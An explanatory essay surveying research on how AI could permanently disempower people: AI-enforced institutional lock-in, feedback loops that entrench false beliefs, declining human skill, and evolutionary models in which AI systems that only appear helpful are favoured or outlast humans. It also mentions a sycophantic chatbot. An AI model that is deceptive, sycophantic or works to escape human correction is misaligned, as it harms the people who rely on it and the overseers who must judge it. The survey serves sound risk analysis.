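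*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. They are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If members of a parliament that uses AI to draft laws can still understand, amend and repeal those laws, they have merely delegated some work. Their power to repeal a law would be worth much less if they could find out what the repeal would do only by asking the system that drafted the law.

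### How advanced AI could make an institution last

Harmful institutions have usually ended eventually, because rulers die, officials change their minds and successors abandon the founders' aims. In their 2022 paper *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI with the full range of human abilities could remove these causes of change. An institution could record its aims in detail, use AI systems to carry them out, and restore those systems from stored copies if they began to depart from those aims.

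Suppose the institution keeps three copies of a record, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year. Every year it compares the copies and replaces any that differs from the other two. The record is in danger only if at least two copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three would have to fail, and the chance drops to about 0.001%. By contrast, people who hand down a tradition have no exact original to check it against.

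Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. The institution would have to face no rival strong enough to overthrow it, and its AI systems would have to follow its aims reliably, which developers can't yet ensure.

The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term persistent path dependence for the possibility that events which could have gone differently will shape civilisation for an extremely long time. In a 2025 essay, he argues against the view that the effects of almost everything short of human extinction eventually fade. AI-enforced institutions are one of his main examples. QWERTY lasted because typists and manufacturers had adapted to each other, but AI could keep an institution in place even if nobody had adapted to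 it, by blocking every attempt to replace it.

These arguments are conjectures about technology that doesn't exist yet. They apply to good institutions as well as bad ones, since the same methods could protect people's right to change course. The danger is greatest if a society makes its arrangements permanent before discovering their faults, which would be an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma.

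### How a false belief could become permanent

Voters can correct an institution only if they can find out that something is wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and language models could lead each other to a false belief and then keep holding it. This feedback loop works like the one between recommenders and their users. People adopt some of a model's answers, and developers then train the next version on what those people write.

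In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making measurements that contain random errors. The AI combines everybody's beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. The weight λ₁ is how much the AI's estimate relies on each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much each person relies on the AI's estimate. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

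(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the total weight of an old measurement by the number on the left. If both weights are 0.09, that number is 0.81, and after ten trips the old measurement has only 12% of its original weight. If both are 0.11, the number is 1.21, and after ten trips the measurement has almost seven times its original weight. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can never outweigh early errors whose weight keeps growing this way.

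This result depends on the model's assumption that people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they and others said earlier. If they knew exactly what the answer was based on, they could avoid counting the same evidence twice. The assumption is fairly realistic, because a chatbot's users can't normally see whose opinions went into its training.

The threshold is less alarming than it looks, because an AI with more users will probably give less weight to each one. If it divides a total weight of 1 equally among them, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. To meet that condition, people would have to trust the AI more than themselves, however many of them there were. The theorem also shows only that the final belief will be wrong, not by how much. If 100 people start with unrelated errors of about 10 units each, their average will typically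 be off by only about 1 unit. The model also leaves out anything the AI learns from sources other than people.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each simulated person had an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions became less varied and gathered near one end of the scale. However, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and didn't test how they would respond to new evidence against the shared view. The simulation is therefore evidence that opinions can converge, but not that they would resist correction.

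### What real conversations with chatbots show

Qiu and colleagues also looked for a loss of diversity in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together. Diversity is high if two randomly chosen concepts tend to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

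Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may rise because people learn to use chatbots for more kinds of things. When they counted concepts on all subjects, diversity fell for both models.

The more specific test used the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If newer versions return users' earlier ideas to them, diversity should start to fall faster at those dates. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, though for one switch the result depended on the measure of diversity. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for time, language and other differences. All six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

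This is early evidence of an effect on real users, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might have attracted different uses, or something else might have changed at the same time. The data also record what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. For example, someone who asks a chatbot only about tax law may have varied opinions about religion.

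Loss of diversity could still be a useful early warning, because it can appear long before a belief becomes permanent. But opinions also become less varied when people learn the truth, as they did when people learned that the earth goes round the sun. To tell learning from lock-in, researchers could show people good evidence against the majority view and see whether they change their minds.

### When skill and training data decline together

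People who rely on AI may also become worse at producing the knowledge that developers use to train it. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines human skill, data quality and model capability in one set of equations. In these equations, skilled people produce good data, which improves models. Heavy reliance on AI reduces skill and fills the training data with material that earlier models generated.

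In the equation for skill, people gain skill by thinking unaided and lose it by handing mental work to AI. If they hand over a share u of the work and both rates are set to 1, skill settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when they hand over 20%, 1 at 50% and 0.25 at 80%. Education can offset some of the loss, and adding 0.2 to the gains would double skill at 80% reliance, from 0.25 to 0.5.

In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Wu and colleagues report that the whole system goes from improving to declining when reliance on AI passes a critical level. Skill and data quality fall, and the models settle at a low level with little diversity. Wu and colleagues call their model conceptual and say it hasn't been quantitatively validated.

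The simulation's tipping point is also less clear than it sounds, because it is just where the curve for data quality bends most sharply. With the simple relations the simulation uses, its equations have only one steady state for each level of reliance, and that state worsens smoothly as reliance increases. Reliance is a fixed setting in these equations, so if people reduced it, their skill would recover. To describe lock-in, the model would have to include something that stops people from reducing their reliance, such as deadlines set by employers that nobody could meet without AI.

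### Whether AI's need for people protects them

If institutions serve people because they need people, AI systems might too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this idea with a model of natural selection in which families of AI systems compete for computing power. A system can either use all its resources to copy itself or use some of them to help people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. The model doesn't assume that AI systems want anything. The kinds that get copied most become the most common.

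Even if AI systems need people, helpful behaviour spreads among the systems only if people reward it specifically. If helpful systems make society richer, unhelpful ones benefit too, without giving anything up to help. In the basic version of the model, a fault or a power failure disables many copies of an AI system at once, and people reward the copies that helped them by giving priority to restoring them.

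Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of training cycles, and helping people uses 10% of a system's resources. If no system can recover without people, and people restore only helpful systems, selection favours a family that behaves helpfully 0.02 / 0.10 = 20% of the time. If the family's capacity to restore itself is a tenth of people's, the figure falls to about 10%, and at about a fifth it reaches zero. The figure is also zero if people identify helpful systems with less than about 86% accuracy, even when the family depends entirely on people.

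People could lose this protection if AI systems became able to restore themselves, or so numerous that people's help was spread too thinly. People could also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and even those who don't do it benefit from it.

The return of GPT-4o suggests that it would be hard to check accurately whether AI systems are good for the people who use them. OpenAI restored the model because users were attached to it, although its successor was less sycophantic. People may restore systems they like even when those systems aren't good for them.

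Lo and Zhao find that direct control can help, but only within limits. In one example, people restrict the copying of systems they judge unhelpful, but they misjudge one system in ten. Genuinely helpful systems do best if the restriction cuts copying by 12% to 56%. A weaker restriction leaves unhelpful systems with the advantage, and a stronger one favours systems that only appear helpful. The benefit can also disappear after control ends. In another example, people then treat all systems alike, and within one human generation the ratio of fully helpful to unhelpful systems falls to about 8% of its former value.

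Even if selection favours some helpfulness in AI systems, it may be too little for people to survive. In the model, AI systems that can't recover from failures without people can't eliminate people, because the number of AI systems collapses as the human population shrinks. If AI systems can recover alone, the outcome may depend on chance. People came out ahead in 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened.

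Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also treat a person's willingness to check AI systems as an inherited trait. This probably makes the problem look harder than it is, because a government can pay inspectors from taxes, as many do for food safety. But the government then has to be able to judge AI systems independently.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic about mutual dependence. His model covers physical, psychological and social relations between people and AI, and he derives conditions under which the two reach a stable, beneficial balance. That balance requires institutions that let people challenge and reverse what AI systems do. In his simulations, too little or too much governance could lead to domination, a lock-in with little benefit, or restricted development.

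Chakraborty builds governance into his equations as a stabilising force, so his results describe what institutions could achieve if they kept working. Lo and Zhao instead use their model to ask whether the behaviour that sustains cooperation would survive as people and AI change. Stable cooperation therefore seems possible, but it may need continuing support from the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

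### What societies could measure and protect

In the table below, only the claim about new chatbot versions is based on data from real users. The others are based on models or conjecture. The table also lists evidence that could help test each claim.

| Claim | Support so far | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions neglect people they no longer need | Conjecture, with a partial parallel in oil-rich states | The share of major decisions that AI systems make, and whether public opposition still changes policy |
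| Advanced AI could make an institution last almost indefinitely | Conjecture about future technology | Little that anyone could collect in advance |
| A feedback loop can make a false belief permanent | Mathematical model, with a simulation of converging opinions | Experiments that give people evidence against the shared belief |
| New chatbot versions make users' messages less diverse | Measured on one website, with an uncertain cause | Random assignment of users to old and new versions |
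| Heavy reliance makes skill, data and models decline together | Mathematical model and simulation | The variety of people's own writing, and models' performance on unfamiliar problems |
| AI's dependence on people keeps it helpful | Mathematical model and simulation | Which AI systems people restore after a failure, and whether those systems had helped them |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue and insist that AI systems produce output people can understand. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps. Companies gain more by evading a limit when complying with it means giving up more value, and a country that accepts strict limits may fall behind others.

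A country can more easily protect the few institutions that would have to force everyone else to change. An election office could keep enough trained staff to count paper ballots by hand, and a court could have its judges decide some cases without AI. Both would work a little more slowly, but the cost to the wider economy would be small.
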